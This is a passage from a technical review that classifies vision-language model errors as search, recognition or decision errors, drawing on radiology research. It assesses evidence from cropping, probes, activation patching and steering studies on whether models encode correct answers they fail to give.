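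Training the reader is another option. The contrast between radiologists and students suggests that experience changes what people register in an image, but the two groups differ in more than practice at recognizing nodules. Brunyé and colleagues describe more direct evidence from a training experiment that used videos of infants with epilepsy. All the medical students heard an expert's narration, and those who also saw the video with everything outside the expert's focus blurred made better diagnoses afterwards. The students may have learned where to look, what to notice there or how to interpret it. A diagnosis score cannot distinguish between these or show whether the gain was in sensitivity.

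### Rare targets and the willingness to report

Readers also miss more targets when they expect them to be rare. Screening for breast cancer finds only a few cancers per thousand women, while laboratory studies usually put a target in half of the images. In one experiment that Brunyé and colleagues cite, untrained observers detected about 93% of targets when half of the images contained one, but about 70% when only 1% did, although the targets were no harder to see. Radiologists show a similar effect. They missed substantially more cancers when researchers slipped test mammograms into ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, than when they read the same cases in a laboratory session where half were positive.

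We cannot tell from the detection rates alone whether people became less sensitive to targets or more reluctant to report them. Suppose the observers had a false-alarm rate of 7% when targets were common, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.95. If only their criterion moved, false alarms would have fallen from 7% to under 1% as hits fell from 93% to 70%. If false alarms stayed at 7%, $d'$ would have fallen to about 2.0. Brunyé and colleagues attribute the misses mainly to people ending their search too soon, which would be a search error and a loss of sensitivity. A higher threshold for reporting would be a decision error, and raising the proportion of targets should correct it without making anyone better at seeing them.

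Telling readers to expect more abnormalities does not reliably produce the effect. On chest X-rays, Van De Luecht and Reed found that expectations about prevalence did not change diagnostic accuracy, although readers who expected high prevalence took 2.32 seconds longer to decide.

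## Defining the three errors for a vision-language model

Researchers have to infer a radiologist's errors from viewing times, but they can test a model more directly by rerunning it on the same image with one thing changed. They can point out a region, ask a simpler question, or read and replace the model's internal vectors.

Suppose a photograph of a crowded kitchen shows a blue banana on a far shelf, and a model asked for the banana's colour answers "yellow". This could be any of three errors, each harder to test for than it sounds. The model made a search error if it never used the image patches that show the banana, but answers "blue" once someone points them out. It made a recognition error if pointing them out does not help and neither other questions nor a probe (a small classifier trained to read a fact from the model's vectors) recovers the colour. It made a decision error if the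 colour reached the vectors that produce the answer but the model still answered "yellow".

### Pointing out the region

The usual test for a search error is to crop the image. In an example from *MRFD* (2025), a model answers that a photograph contains no laptop, although there is one on a desk. Given only the part of the photograph around the desk, it answers correctly. This suggests, but does not prove, that the model had overlooked the desk.

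Two groups ran this kind of test on many questions and came to opposite conclusions. Bousselham, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *LOCI*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 191 questions of V\*, a benchmark about small objects in detailed photographs. Adding crops of the relevant objects raised accuracy from 83.8% to 98.2%, reducing the number of wrong answers from 31 to about 3. They concluded that the model's main difficulty was finding the right place. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, used questions about writing in photographs. When the writing took up less than 0.5% of the image, a crop raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5 from 39.4% to 70.0% and that of GPT-4o from 65.8% to 75.6%. But in LLaVA-1.5 and three other open models, most layers attended more to the correct region than to other regions of the same size, and this preference was about as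 strong when the answer was wrong as when it was right. They concluded that the models had found the writing but could not make it out.

The crop results fit both conclusions because a crop both selects a region and magnifies it. Enlarging the crop to the model's normal input size spreads the same letters over more patches, so the vision encoder can use separate vectors for strokes that previously shared one. A proper search test has to indicate the region without adding detail.

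Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Reason*, came close to such a test. Their version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B first writes the coordinates of a box around the region it needs. Software then amplifies what the model takes from the patches in that box, and the model goes on to answer. Normally, the output of an attention step is a weighted sum, $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$, where $v_j$ is the vector on offer at position $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is the share of attention it gets. Doubling the vectors in the boxed region $P$ changes the output to

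$$o' = o + \sum_{j \in P} \alpha_j v_j$$

The doubling adds no new pixels. With the same trained weights and the same procedure for predicting boxes, it raised accuracy on V\* from 76.9% to 82.6%. Chen and colleagues then replaced the model's boxes with reference boxes, which corrected between 16% and 38% of the remaining errors, depending on the benchmark. Most of the remaining errors persisted even with the right patches doubled, so they were probably not search errors. Some still could be, because under the formula, doubling a region's vectors adds almost nothing if the region gets almost none of the attention. The method may therefore fail to correct the clearest search errors.

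A successful repair is also ambiguous, because marking a region can correct a decision error as well as a search error. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) highlighted the image regions that a model's later layers had attended to, then asked the question again. Accuracy improved in four model families. The highlights came from the model's own attention, so they could hardly have revealed a place it had ignored. Similarly, in the 1990 experiment, radiology residents benefited from circles around spots they had already looked at. The search test therefore needs evidence that the model had not already used the region in its first run.

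A model may have made a search error even if a crop fails to help. *LookWise* (2026) describes a question about what a road sign prohibits, where the correct answer is "speeding". The model answered "slow down" when shown a crop of the sign, which read "SLOW DOWN". *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (2023) found that cropping helped with reading text and naming attributes but made counting and location questions harder, since these need the whole picture.

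### Eliciting or decoding the fact

Once the model has the right region, we can test whether it has extracted the fact. The simplest test is a yes-or-no question, but a model that tends to say "yes" can seem to recognize more than it does. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, guard against this by asking four questions about each picture. One uses the correct name, such as "pale tussock moth", and the other three use wrong names from the same category. The model passes only if it says "yes" to the correct name and "no" to the rest. A model that always says "yes" never passes, and one that answers at random has a 1 in 16 chance of passing. The test is still easier than naming the moth unaided.

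A probe, which is a small classifier, can detect facts that questioning the model doesn't reveal. If it can detect "blue" from the vectors of the banana's patches, the encoder captured the colour. The model may still have made a recognition error, because the colour must also get from the image positions to the positions where the model forms its answer. A failed probe is weaker evidence about what the encoder captured, since the fact may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect.

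In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) separated finding a region from reading it inside Qwen3-VL-8B. They showed the model a strip of panels, each with a letter inside a shape, and asked, for example, for the letter inside the star. They then used activation patching, which replaces internal vectors in one run with those from another to see whether the answer changes. The replacement vector came from the last position before the answer in a second run with a different strip and a question about a different shape.

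Copying in another run's vector from layer 20 or earlier left the answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. With a vector from layers 23 to 29, the model gave the letter in its own image at the panel position the other run had been asked about, so the vector evidently held a location but not yet a letter. From layer 30 on, the model gave the other run's letter in at least 95% of cases. A wrong location in the middle layers would be a search error, and a wrong letter from the right location would be a recognition error.

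The task was artificial, and researchers cannot check the same layers for every question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the route visual information takes through the model changes with the prompt's wording. The model seemed to take the answer directly from the image positions when a prompt asked an open question about what an object was, but some of the information travelled through the text positions when the prompt listed possible answers. Researchers therefore must find out where a fact should appear for each kind of prompt before they can say that it is missing.

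### Showing that the model had the fact

An error is a decision error only if the fact was available when the model answered. *Encoded but Disconnected* (Zhang, 2026) shows how easily a test of this condition can mislead. The study took errors that three models made on POPE's yes/no questions about objects and applied each model's final output step to its intermediate layers. In 68% to 91% of the errors, at least one intermediate layer favoured the correct answer, which makes many of them look like decision errors.

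But the result depended almost entirely on which way the model had erred. An intermediate layer favoured "yes" in 95% to 100% of cases where the model wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in less than 5% of cases where it wrongly answered "yes". Layers that lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows would produce the same figures. With only two possible answers and 12 or more layers, it is also easy to find one that favours the correct answer by chance. Zhang then copied intermediate vectors from questions the model had answered correctly into questions it had got wrong. This changed at most one answer in 50 at any layer, so the readable signal apparently had little influence on the output.

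A readout used to diagnose decision errors should therefore be accurate for absent objects as well as present ones. Ideally, changing the vectors it reads should also change the model's answer. Without that second check, "the model had the fact" means only that an outside observer could have found the fact in those vectors.

### Where the comparison with radiologists breaks down

A radiologist sees a nodule far from the point of gaze only in blurred peripheral vision, but a model's encoder processes every patch of an image at once and through the same number of layers. A search error in a model therefore occurs after the encoder has run, when later computation fails to use vectors that already exist. Because patches exchange information inside the encoder, a region's content may still influence the output even if later computation ignores that region's own vectors.

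Attention differs from gaze, although maps of the two look alike. A person looks at one point at a time. The language model in Qwen3-VL-8B has 1,152 heads (the parallel units that carry out attention), 32 in each of its 36 layers, and every head divides its attention over all the available positions each time the model produces a token. An average over heads can show strong attention to a region that few of the influential heads are using. Some positions also attract attention regardless of the question, so Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues divided each map by the map for the same image when the model was asked for a general description.

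Dwell time has no counterpart either. Every patch passes through the same layers, whatever it shows, so nothing corresponds to the 600-millisecond threshold between recognition and decision errors, and the 1978 percentages for chest films do not apply to models. A model can use more computation on a hard question by writing out its reasoning before it answers, but the extra steps are for the whole image rather than a single patch.

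Some of the seeing happens inside the language model, so the boundary between encoder and language model does not separate seeing from deciding either. In Qwen3-VL, the first three layers of the language model receive features from the encoder, and image positions can keep exchanging information in every layer. Gandikota and colleagues found that the heads that match the word "star" to the right panel are in layers 15 to 21 of the language model. An error that arises inside the language model may therefore be a search or recognition error, and training may correct it even if the encoder is frozen.

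### Models that crop and zoom

Models that use tools to crop and enlarge parts of an image search it almost as a person does. They first receive the whole image, somewhat as a radiologist forms an overall impression, and then choose which parts to inspect more closely. Researchers can read the list of crops like a record of eye fixations. If none of the crops contains the relevant object, the model made a search error in the radiologists' sense, although it may still have gotten some information about the object from the full image.

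Bousselham and colleagues built LOCI, in which one copy of the model, the locator, writes code that cuts up to four crops from the image. Another copy, the critic, checks whether the crops are enough to answer the question and, if not, prompts the locator with what to look for next. This repeats for up to ten rounds. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the locator alone raised accuracy on V\* from 83.8% to 89.2%, and adding the critic raised it to 92.7%. When the critic could also read the locator's reasoning, accuracy fell to 87.2%, because the critic then accepted crops that did not show what was needed.

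Bousselham and colleagues also found that a locator could keep exploring the wrong region. *ActiveScope* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that was looking for a dog but settled on a rock. Moving to the region with the next-highest attention did not help, but hiding the rock did. The model failed to find the dog because it had misrecognized the rock, so one mistake can belong to two classes depending on which object we ask about. *ActiveScope* treats finding only some of several targets as a separate failure, which resembles a radiologist finding one abnormality but missing a second.

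### Hard cases

Some details are smaller than a patch. In Qwen2.5-VL, each vector that reaches the language model covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a digit ten pixels high shares its vector with whatever surrounds it. Marking the digit does not help, but magnifying it may. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, an older model, BLIP-2, read "moma" as "ama" until they enlarged the word. This is a recognition error, even though a crop repairs it. Whether training could correct it depends on where the detail was lost. If shrinking the photograph before encoding has merged the strokes, no change to the model's weights can restore them. If the strokes survive in the pixels but not in the encoder's vectors, training the encoder might help.

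Such losses may be less common than the large gains from cropping suggest. Chen and colleagues used the same data and training method to train a second version of their model, which crops the chosen region and encodes it again to get fresh detail. This version had no consistent advantage over the one that only amplifies existing vectors. It scored slightly lower on V\* (80.9% against 82.6%) and on HR-Bench, a test with very large images (71.8% against 73.6%), but slightly higher on a third benchmark that has many more questions than the other two (92.3% against 91.6%).

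A model may also recognize an actor in a photograph but give the wrong birthplace. To find out why, Vo and colleagues repeat the question with the actor's name in it. If the model still fails, it lacks the fact, and none of the three classes applies because the birthplace was never in the image. If it now succeeds, it knew the birthplace but did not connect it to the actor it had recognized. This is a decision error by the definitions used here, though very different from a radiologist dismissing a nodule. Earlier work cited by Vo and colleagues found that the model identifies the person too late in its sequence of layers for the layers that look up facts to use the name, and that asking it to name the person first improves its answers.

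A model may recognize an object but leave it out of its description. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, report that Gemini correctly identified a hospital ward but did not mention it when describing the scene. They call this a scene understanding error, and it fits the definition of a decision error. But they established it with follow-up questions, such as whether the person next to a wall has an object in their hands, which direct the model to part of the image. A correct reply shows that the model can recognize the object when directed to it, but not that it did so while writing the description. The prompt also instructed models to leave out objects that do not help explain the scene, so some omissions may have followed that instruction rather than been errors.

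The three classes were designed for misses, while much of the work on preference optimization concerns objects that models invent. An invented object has no region to point out, but the tests can be adapted. Suppose a caption mentions a knife next to a bowl, and there is no knife. If the model mistook a spoon for a knife, it made a recognition error. If its vectors encoded the absence of a knife and the caption mentioned one anyway, it made a decision error. If it never used the area around the bowl and withdraws the claim when someone points that area out, the mistake is better described as a search error. Murlidaran and Eckstein make part of this distinction. They count it as a recognition error when Gemini mistook a lamp for a second gun, and as a hallucination when an older model mentioned a frisbee that matched nothing in the picture.

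A model can also read an image correctly but misapply the question. *Beyond Perception Errors* tested 14 models on the same finished board games under the usual rules and under reversed rules where, for example, three in a row loses. Average accuracy was 67.1% under the usual rules and 52.5% under the reversed ones. When the questions covered only what was on the board, such as who had three in a row, accuracy was almost the same (71.0% and 68.8%). Replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words also brought the two scores within about two points of each other. Most of the extra errors under reversed rules are therefore decision errors, but they come from the models' habit of reading "winner" in its usual sense and have little to do with how much visual evidence the models require. The models also got about 30% of the direct questions wrong, so they had probably misread many boards as well.

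### Other ways of sorting errors

Murlidaran and Eckstein distinguish detection, recognition and scene understanding errors, hallucinations, and "spatial dependence" errors, in which a model's description relies on different parts of the image than people's descriptions do. Their detection errors cover any relevant object the model failed to detect, so they combine search errors with some recognition errors. They tested nine models released between 2017 and 2025 on 100 ordinary photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations. On the film stills, the four older models made many errors of every kind, while the five newer ones, up to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, made almost none except spatial dependence errors.

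The direction of this trend is believable, because the newer models' descriptions were also much closer to the best human ones. The size of the drop in each category is less certain, because Murlidaran and Eckstein used different checks for the two groups. They could check the older models against the output of a built-in object detector, but had to rely on follow-up questions for the newer ones, which can make a model look better than it was when it wrote the description. The spatial dependence measure is also rough, because it covers a third of the image at a time and correlates the effects on human and model descriptions, so each correlation rests on three values. It also measures disagreement with people, and a model can rely on a different part of the image and still be right.

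Other schemes also include errors that are not visual. *MMErroR* (2026) separates perception errors from errors of knowledge, question comprehension and reasoning, and *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) adapts radiologists' error classes to models' written reasoning.

Vo and colleagues go furthest in tying each category to a test. Their attribution tree is for questions that require both recognizing something and knowing a fact about it. They first use the four yes/no questions to check whether the model recognizes the subject. If it doesn't, they check whether damage to the image caused the failure. If it does, they check whether the original answer was correct. If that answer was wrong, they check whether naming the subject in the question corrects it. These four tests lead to five outcomes. The table gives the range across four open models for questions about plants and animals and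 for questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings.

| Outcome | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks etc. | Class in the terms used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | at most 20.8% | at most 34.9% | none |
| Subject not recognized | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% | search or recognition |
| Subject recognized, fact known but not recalled | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% | decision |
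| Subject recognized, fact unknown | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% | not a visual error |
| Recognition lost through image damage | created for the test | created for the test | recognition |

The success rates are low partly because Vo and colleagues removed any question that one of the models could answer from a blank image. They also made the damaged images themselves, blurring and compressing pictures until recognition failed, so the tree does not show how often such failures happen in practice. The tree has no separate test for search errors, but that matters less when a picture has one main subject.

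They then tried to match the remedy to the failure. Probes predicted the outcome from each model's vectors before it answered, and GPT-5 applied the corresponding remedy. It repaired the image, identified the subject, rewrote the question to include the name the model itself had given, or supplied relevant facts. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on plants and animals, for example, rose from 6.3% to 45.6%.

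This gain is weaker evidence for accurate diagnosis than it seems. In most cases, the largest part of it came from questions where GPT-5 supplied missing facts, which would help almost any model that lacked them. The probes were also barely better than chance at telling facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but did not recall (an average score of 53.5, against 49.8 for guessing). Rewriting the question is the more informative remedy for decision errors because it adds no outside facts. It also improved accuracy, so some of the wrong answers came from the model's failure to combine knowledge and recognition it already had.

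## Whether the correct answer is already encoded when a model gets it wrong

When a model calls a blue banana yellow, researchers can test whether its internal vectors encode the blue. If they do, training might correct the answer just by changing how the model uses that information. Otherwise, training has to improve how the model finds or extracts the color. Several studies have found the correct answer encoded in models that then gave a wrong one. This evidence is good for some tasks, but finding the answer in the vectors is weaker proof than it seems that the error lies in how the model uses it. For other tasks, the failure seems to come earlier.

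### Recoloured objects

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in unusual colours. After every layer, they applied the model's final output step to the last position to see how it would score the pictured colour and the object's usual colour if it stopped there. On average, the pictured colour overtook the usual one between 36% and 71% of the way through the network, depending on the model. At the final layer of the seven smaller models, the pictured colour was ahead for between 58% and 96% of the pictures. The share was higher in larger versions of the weakest models, rising from 58% to 87% for InternVL2 and from 75% to 96% for Qwen2-VL.

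The researchers then checked whether the models encoded the colour less clearly when they answered with the usual colour. For each object, they measured the distance between the model's vectors for the altered picture and for a normal one. A model that had missed the blue should have produced similar vectors for both. But the average distance in successful runs was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the distance in failed runs, and in six of the ten models the difference was not statistically significant. Linear probes gave the same result. A tenth of the way through the network, they already reached an AUC of 0.865 or more. (AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes and failures.

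Across the seven smaller models, the gap between the two scores at the final layer correlated strongly with the success rate (ρ = 0.847), but encoding strength hardly did (ρ = 0.198). But seven models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation with encoding strength, and the strong correlation is almost guaranteed because a run counted as a success when the pictured colour had the higher final score. Individual pictures provide better evidence. Over 3,451 runs, encoding strength predicted success with an AUC of 0.528, barely better than guessing.

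Even this result has two problems. The probes seem to have learned to tell altered pictures from normal ones, which is easier than naming the colour, and Nooralahzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. The final scores also match the models' accuracy poorly. In a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, InternVL2 was right 83.6% of the time, although the pictured colour had led in the final scores for only 58% of all 493. Many of its "failed" runs probably ended in right answers, which would help explain why their vectors looked like those of the successful runs.

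The researchers then used activation patching, copying vectors from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. Replacing the vectors at every position in one layer changed 60% to 84% of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one, while replacing only the vector at the last position changed at most 1%. The larger effect is almost guaranteed, because once every vector in a layer comes from the yellow-banana run, the later layers repeat that run's computation.

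Replacing only the image positions is a more informative test, because the question positions keep any information they already have from the blue banana. This produced 70% of the full effect in Qwen2-VL, 81% in the smaller InternVL2 and at least 97% in the other models tested. At that depth, the models were still taking the colour mainly from the image positions. However, all the patches pushed the models towards "yellow", so none shows that a failed run contained a usable "blue".

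Steering comes closer to showing that. The researchers averaged the difference between vectors for altered and normal pictures, then added a multiple of this average to every position while the model answered. The average covers objects of many colours, so it does not specify a particular one, and the colour in a corrected answer probably came from the model's own processing of that example. With the best of several layers and strengths, steering raised accuracy by 1.4 percentage points in LLaVA-v1.5 and 3.4 in both Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. A more selective method used a small extra network to split the vectors into separate features, then strengthened those typical of altered pictures and weakened those typical of normal ones. It raised accuracy by 2.0 points in both LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2-VL, and by 3.8 in InternVL2, or 11 more right answers out of 293. Steering worked best in early layers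 and hardly helped InternVL2 at the layer where the pictured colour usually becomes the leading answer, so the error probably starts well before the final choice of word.

### Counts that lose to the language prior

Counting allows a more specific test because the probe has to recover a particular number. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) used pairs of pictures, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of 197 normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 pictures it got right, it gave the same answer after the edit.

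The probes were trained to predict counts from ordinary photographs, so they could not learn quirks of the edited pictures. Zhou and colleagues applied them to the last position at every layer. When the model wrongly gave the usual count, a probe at some intermediate layer gave the true count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Chance is a less likely explanation here than with yes/no questions, because there are nine possible counts. In the remaining errors, the true count was never clearly readable at the last position. The model may have missed the third leg, or the information may have stayed in the image positions, which these probes did not cover.

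Even when the count was readable, it had little effect on the output until late in the network. In the 3-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues replaced the last position's vector in the normal run with the one from the edited run. This raised the logit for "three" relative to "two" by 0.067 when done just before layer 27, by 0.223 just after that layer, and by 0.301 at the end. The last replacement reproduces the edited run's output exactly, so 0.301 is the average effect of the whole edit, which means that an extra leg in plain view raised the odds of "three" over "two" by only about 35%.

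After the replacement, the image positions still encoded the normal ostrich, and later layers could extract the count of two legs from them again. The small effects in the middle layers therefore do not prove that the model wasn't using the count there.

El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, studied simpler pictures with one to nine shapes on a white background. Most of their probes recovered the true count well in four models of up to 8 billion parameters, and almost perfectly in Qwen3-VL-8B. Probes for the true count levelled off at earlier layers than probes for the model's own answer. The two nonlinear types of probe also read the two numbers from almost unrelated directions in the vectors. To see whether the direction for the true count affects the answer, they changed the last vector $x$ in InternVL2-1B to

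$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{RMS}(x)\,\frac{w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}}}{\lVert w_{\text{true}} - w_{\text{answer}} \rVert}$$

where each $w$ is the probe's direction for a count, $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\mathrm{RMS}(x)$ scales the change to the size of the vector. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on one set of pictures and by 6 to 8 points on two others, while random directions did not help. But the formula contains the true count, so the researchers were partly giving the model the answer. The experiment shows that the model can act on this direction, and leaves open whether it had the right count to begin with.

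El-Shangiti and colleagues also tried a correction that does not need the true count. A detector reads the model's vectors and flags likely errors. A new prompt then tells the model that its answer was definitely wrong and asks again. On one set of pictures, this raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy from 34.6% to 50.2%. Random guessing could explain about 8 of those 16 points, because the prompt rules out one of nine counts and a random pick from the other eight would correct one error in eight. The rest of the gain may come from information about the count that the model had but did not use the first time, although the model may also have examined the picture differently on the second attempt.

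### Models that score below their own encoders

Another way to look for unused information is to compare a model with its own vision encoder. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) does this on tasks that need no outside knowledge. In the matching tasks, one picture has a marked point and a second has four, and the task is to choose which of the four corresponds to the first. The researchers asked the full model, then got a separate answer from the encoder alone by choosing the point whose vector was most similar to that of the first picture's point. They used several encoders, including CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on pictures alone.

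| Task | DINOv2 vectors, read directly | CLIP vectors, read directly | Full model with CLIP | Same model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 38.4% | 29.7% | 29.8% |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 53.2% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Which object is closer | 88.7% | 85.2% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Matching parts with the same function | 41.1% | 29.5% | 17.1% | 14.9% |
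| Matching art styles | 67.5% | 76.1% | 53.8% | 43.9% |
| Finding the odd object out in 3D | 59.8% | 50.3% | 32.8% | 30.7% |

The full model with CLIP did worse than a direct reading of CLIP on every task, and on most tasks it did little or no better than with a blank image. The visual vectors mostly stayed informative throughout the projector and the language model. Fu and colleagues concluded that the language model failed to use them.

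These models were weak even for their time, because their developers had trained only the projector and left the encoder and language model frozen. But the same drop appeared in three more widely used models. Newer models do far better on at least one of the tasks. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026), Qwen3-VL-8B gets 95.7% on depth questions from the same benchmark, higher than any of the direct readings in the table.

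It is also unclear whether the errors were decision errors. In the matching tasks, the researchers specified which patches to compare and how. The full model has to find the marked points, relate them to their letters and make the comparison itself. If it fails at any of these steps, it may never encode that point B is the match. For depth, the researchers even trained an additional network on labelled depth images to extract depth from the encoder's vectors. Their results show that the encoder supplied useful information, but a model can have all the information needed for an answer without having computed it.

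### Attention to the right place

Liu and colleagues studied attention in tasks that mostly involve reading text in documents and photographs, using images where people had marked the area containing the answer. In the later layers, patches inside the marked area got more attention than other patches, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers used about 100 marked examples to choose the layers where attention best separated marked patches from the rest. In those layers, a patch from the marked area got more attention than a random patch from elsewhere about 79% to 85% of the time.

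Highlighting the areas that these layers attended to raised the share of exactly correct answers by 3.6 to 11.1 points across eight models. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, rising from 38.5% to 49.6%. However, the researchers had technical trouble extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models, so for those they highlighted the areas that Qwen2.5-VL attended to. These highlights could have marked areas that the model itself had not attended to, which would correct a search error. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, whose highlights came from their own attention, gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

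A model can also attend to the right word in an image without reading it correctly. For example, a layer may give most of its attention to the patches that show a price, while the vectors for those patches do not distinguish a 3 from an 8. That would be a recognition error, but the attention map would look the same as for a correct answer.

Correct answers are also an imperfect standard of comparison, because some of them do not depend on the image. When Zhou and colleagues removed the images from twelve benchmarks, three models answered between 34% and 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 55% to 68% with the images. Similar attention in right and wrong answers is therefore weaker evidence of whether a model used the visual information in either case.

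### Signs that the failure came earlier

The opposite view is that the encoder is at fault. Fu and colleagues were partly responding to Shengbang Tong and colleagues, who had collected pairs of visibly different images that CLIP encodes almost identically and had proposed combining CLIP with other encoders. If two images gave exactly the same vectors, no change to the language model could tell them apart. But Tong and colleagues found their pairs by comparing one summary vector per image, while a vision-language model usually receives a vector for each patch. Two images with similar summary vectors can still have different vectors for the relevant patch.

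The table above also contains evidence for this view. When the task was to match parts with the same function, such as two handles, a direct reading of CLIP got 29.5% and SigLIP, another encoder that learned from captions, got 24.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. DINOv2 got 41.1% on the same pictures, so the pictures contained useful information that the other two encoders did not make easy to read. Fu and colleagues themselves say that encoders are worse than people at judging 3D shape. Training the language model also helped less on the 3D task than on the others.

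A linear probe can do poorly on an encoder's output even when the encoder has captured the correct answer. Zou and Marttinen trained a probe to tell which of two objects was closer from the encoder vectors in Gemma-4-12B, and it was only 62.5% accurate. After the first layer of the language model, the same kind of probe was almost perfect. The later layers get no further input from the image, so the encoder must have passed on the depth information in a form that a linear probe could not use. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probe accuracy rose from 74.0% before the projector to 99.7% just after it.

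The case for an early failure is stronger for relations between parts of a diagram. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) made diagrams of five labelled nodes joined by arrows. Qwen3-VL-8B gave an arrow's colour correctly 80.6% of the time but its direction only 53.9%, when guessing would get 50%. Probes on the encoder read the nodes' colours and shapes well, and improved with depth. For arrows, including their direction, the probes stayed near chance throughout the encoder.

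Yoshida and colleagues describe arrow direction as decodable and conclude that the model may be failing to use it, but they count any accuracy above chance as success and report the best position in each layer. On each set of 200 test diagrams, a two-way probe with no information would average 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so the best of many positions should beat chance by luck alone. When they overwrote the most readable positions with an average vector, the model got much worse at naming the shapes and colours of nodes, which shows that it was using those positions. Its answers about arrow direction barely changed, but they were already so close to chance that they had little room to get worse. A recognition error explains these results at least as well as a decision error.

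Evidence from small details in images supports the same conclusion. Enlarging tiny text produces large gains, which are hard to explain if the models had already read the words.

Removing detail from a picture can sometimes correct a model's error. *SemVink* (2025) used pictures with text or objects hidden in their overall pattern of light and dark, such as a face that appears in a landscape when the viewer steps back. Eleven models recognized almost none of the hidden content, but shrinking the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels raised accuracy above 99%. Since shrinking a picture cannot add information, the originals already contained everything the models needed. The models had apparently made a recognition error by failing to combine many small patches into one large shape.

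Large counts are another likely case. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), simple tools for marking objects let one mid-range model count fifty dots exactly, after previously guessing. Most other models did no better with the tools or got worse. The marks showed that some models pointed imprecisely and others lost track of which dots they had counted. A probe for counts from one to nine would not reveal these failures to find or keep track of objects.

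Optical illusions can separate a model's perception from its recall, but they do not identify the stage at which an error occurs. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) altered well-known illusions so that the correct answer changed, and many models still gave the old answer. These models may have recalled the original illusion, or their vectors may not have captured the alteration. The paper lists both explanations, along with low resolution and weak links between image and text.

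### What a probe adds

A probe can find an answer that the model never worked out. In early trials, Yoshida and colleagues trained a probe to predict the colour of node A, and it was almost perfect at some positions. It was predicting whatever colour was in the patch, whether or not the node was A. They corrected this by adding diagrams without a node A, for which the correct output was that A was missing. The counting pictures used by El-Shangiti and colleagues may allow a similar shortcut. All the shapes have a fixed size and the background is white, so a probe could estimate the number of shapes from the non-white area.

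The depth study by Zou and Marttinen shows how large the difference between a probe and a model can be. They rendered scenes in which the closer of two objects was higher in the picture, although closer things usually appear lower. Qwen3-VL-8B chose the closer object in 42.8% of these scenes, which is worse than guessing. To build their probe, they averaged the vectors in the patches of each object, giving $c_A$ and $c_B$, and computed

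$$z = v \cdot (c_A - c_B)$$

where $v$ is a direction learned from other scenes, in which neither height nor size gave the answer away. A positive $z$ means that A is closer. Its sign was right in 99.0% of the scenes where the model got 42.8%. The probe did depend on the picture. On photographs with the same kind of conflict, its accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% when the researchers replaced the image with plain grey.

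But the researchers gave the probe the outlines of both objects, so it did not have to find them, and the formula compared their depths. The model had to find the mug and the sofa, compare their depths and turn the result into an answer letter. The probe's high accuracy shows that these steps were possible with the vectors available, but not that the model carried them out.

The results were different at the last position, where the model prepares its answer. On the rendered scenes, probes there were generally near chance at telling which object was closer, but could predict the correct answer letter with up to 91.3% accuracy. This makes sense if the model has already converted depth into a letter, which is all it needs by then. For example, if the mug is closer, the correct letter is A when the options are "A: mug, B: sofa" and B when they are swapped. A researcher who probed only for depth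 order at this position would wrongly conclude that the information had never reached it. However, the letter probe can score well just by detecting the model's own choice whenever that choice is correct.

### Strengthening what the model already has

A better test of whether a model could have used a fact is to strengthen the model's own signal without supplying the answer. Zou and Marttinen did this by changing the vectors $h$ of the two objects at one layer:

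$$h_A' = h_A + \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v, \qquad h_B' = h_B - \alpha m\,\mathrm{sign}(z)\,v$$

Here $m$ is the average length of the vectors in that layer and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The direction of the change depends only on $z$, which comes from the model's own vectors, so an incorrect reading pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Accuracy rose from 42.8% to 71.4% in the rendered scenes where height was misleading, and from 50.2% to 90.8% in those where size was misleading. Random directions had almost no effect, and applying the change at the last position raised accuracy only to 47.6% and 51.0%, respectively. These results are the clearest evidence that a model encoded usable information about the correct answer but gave a different one.

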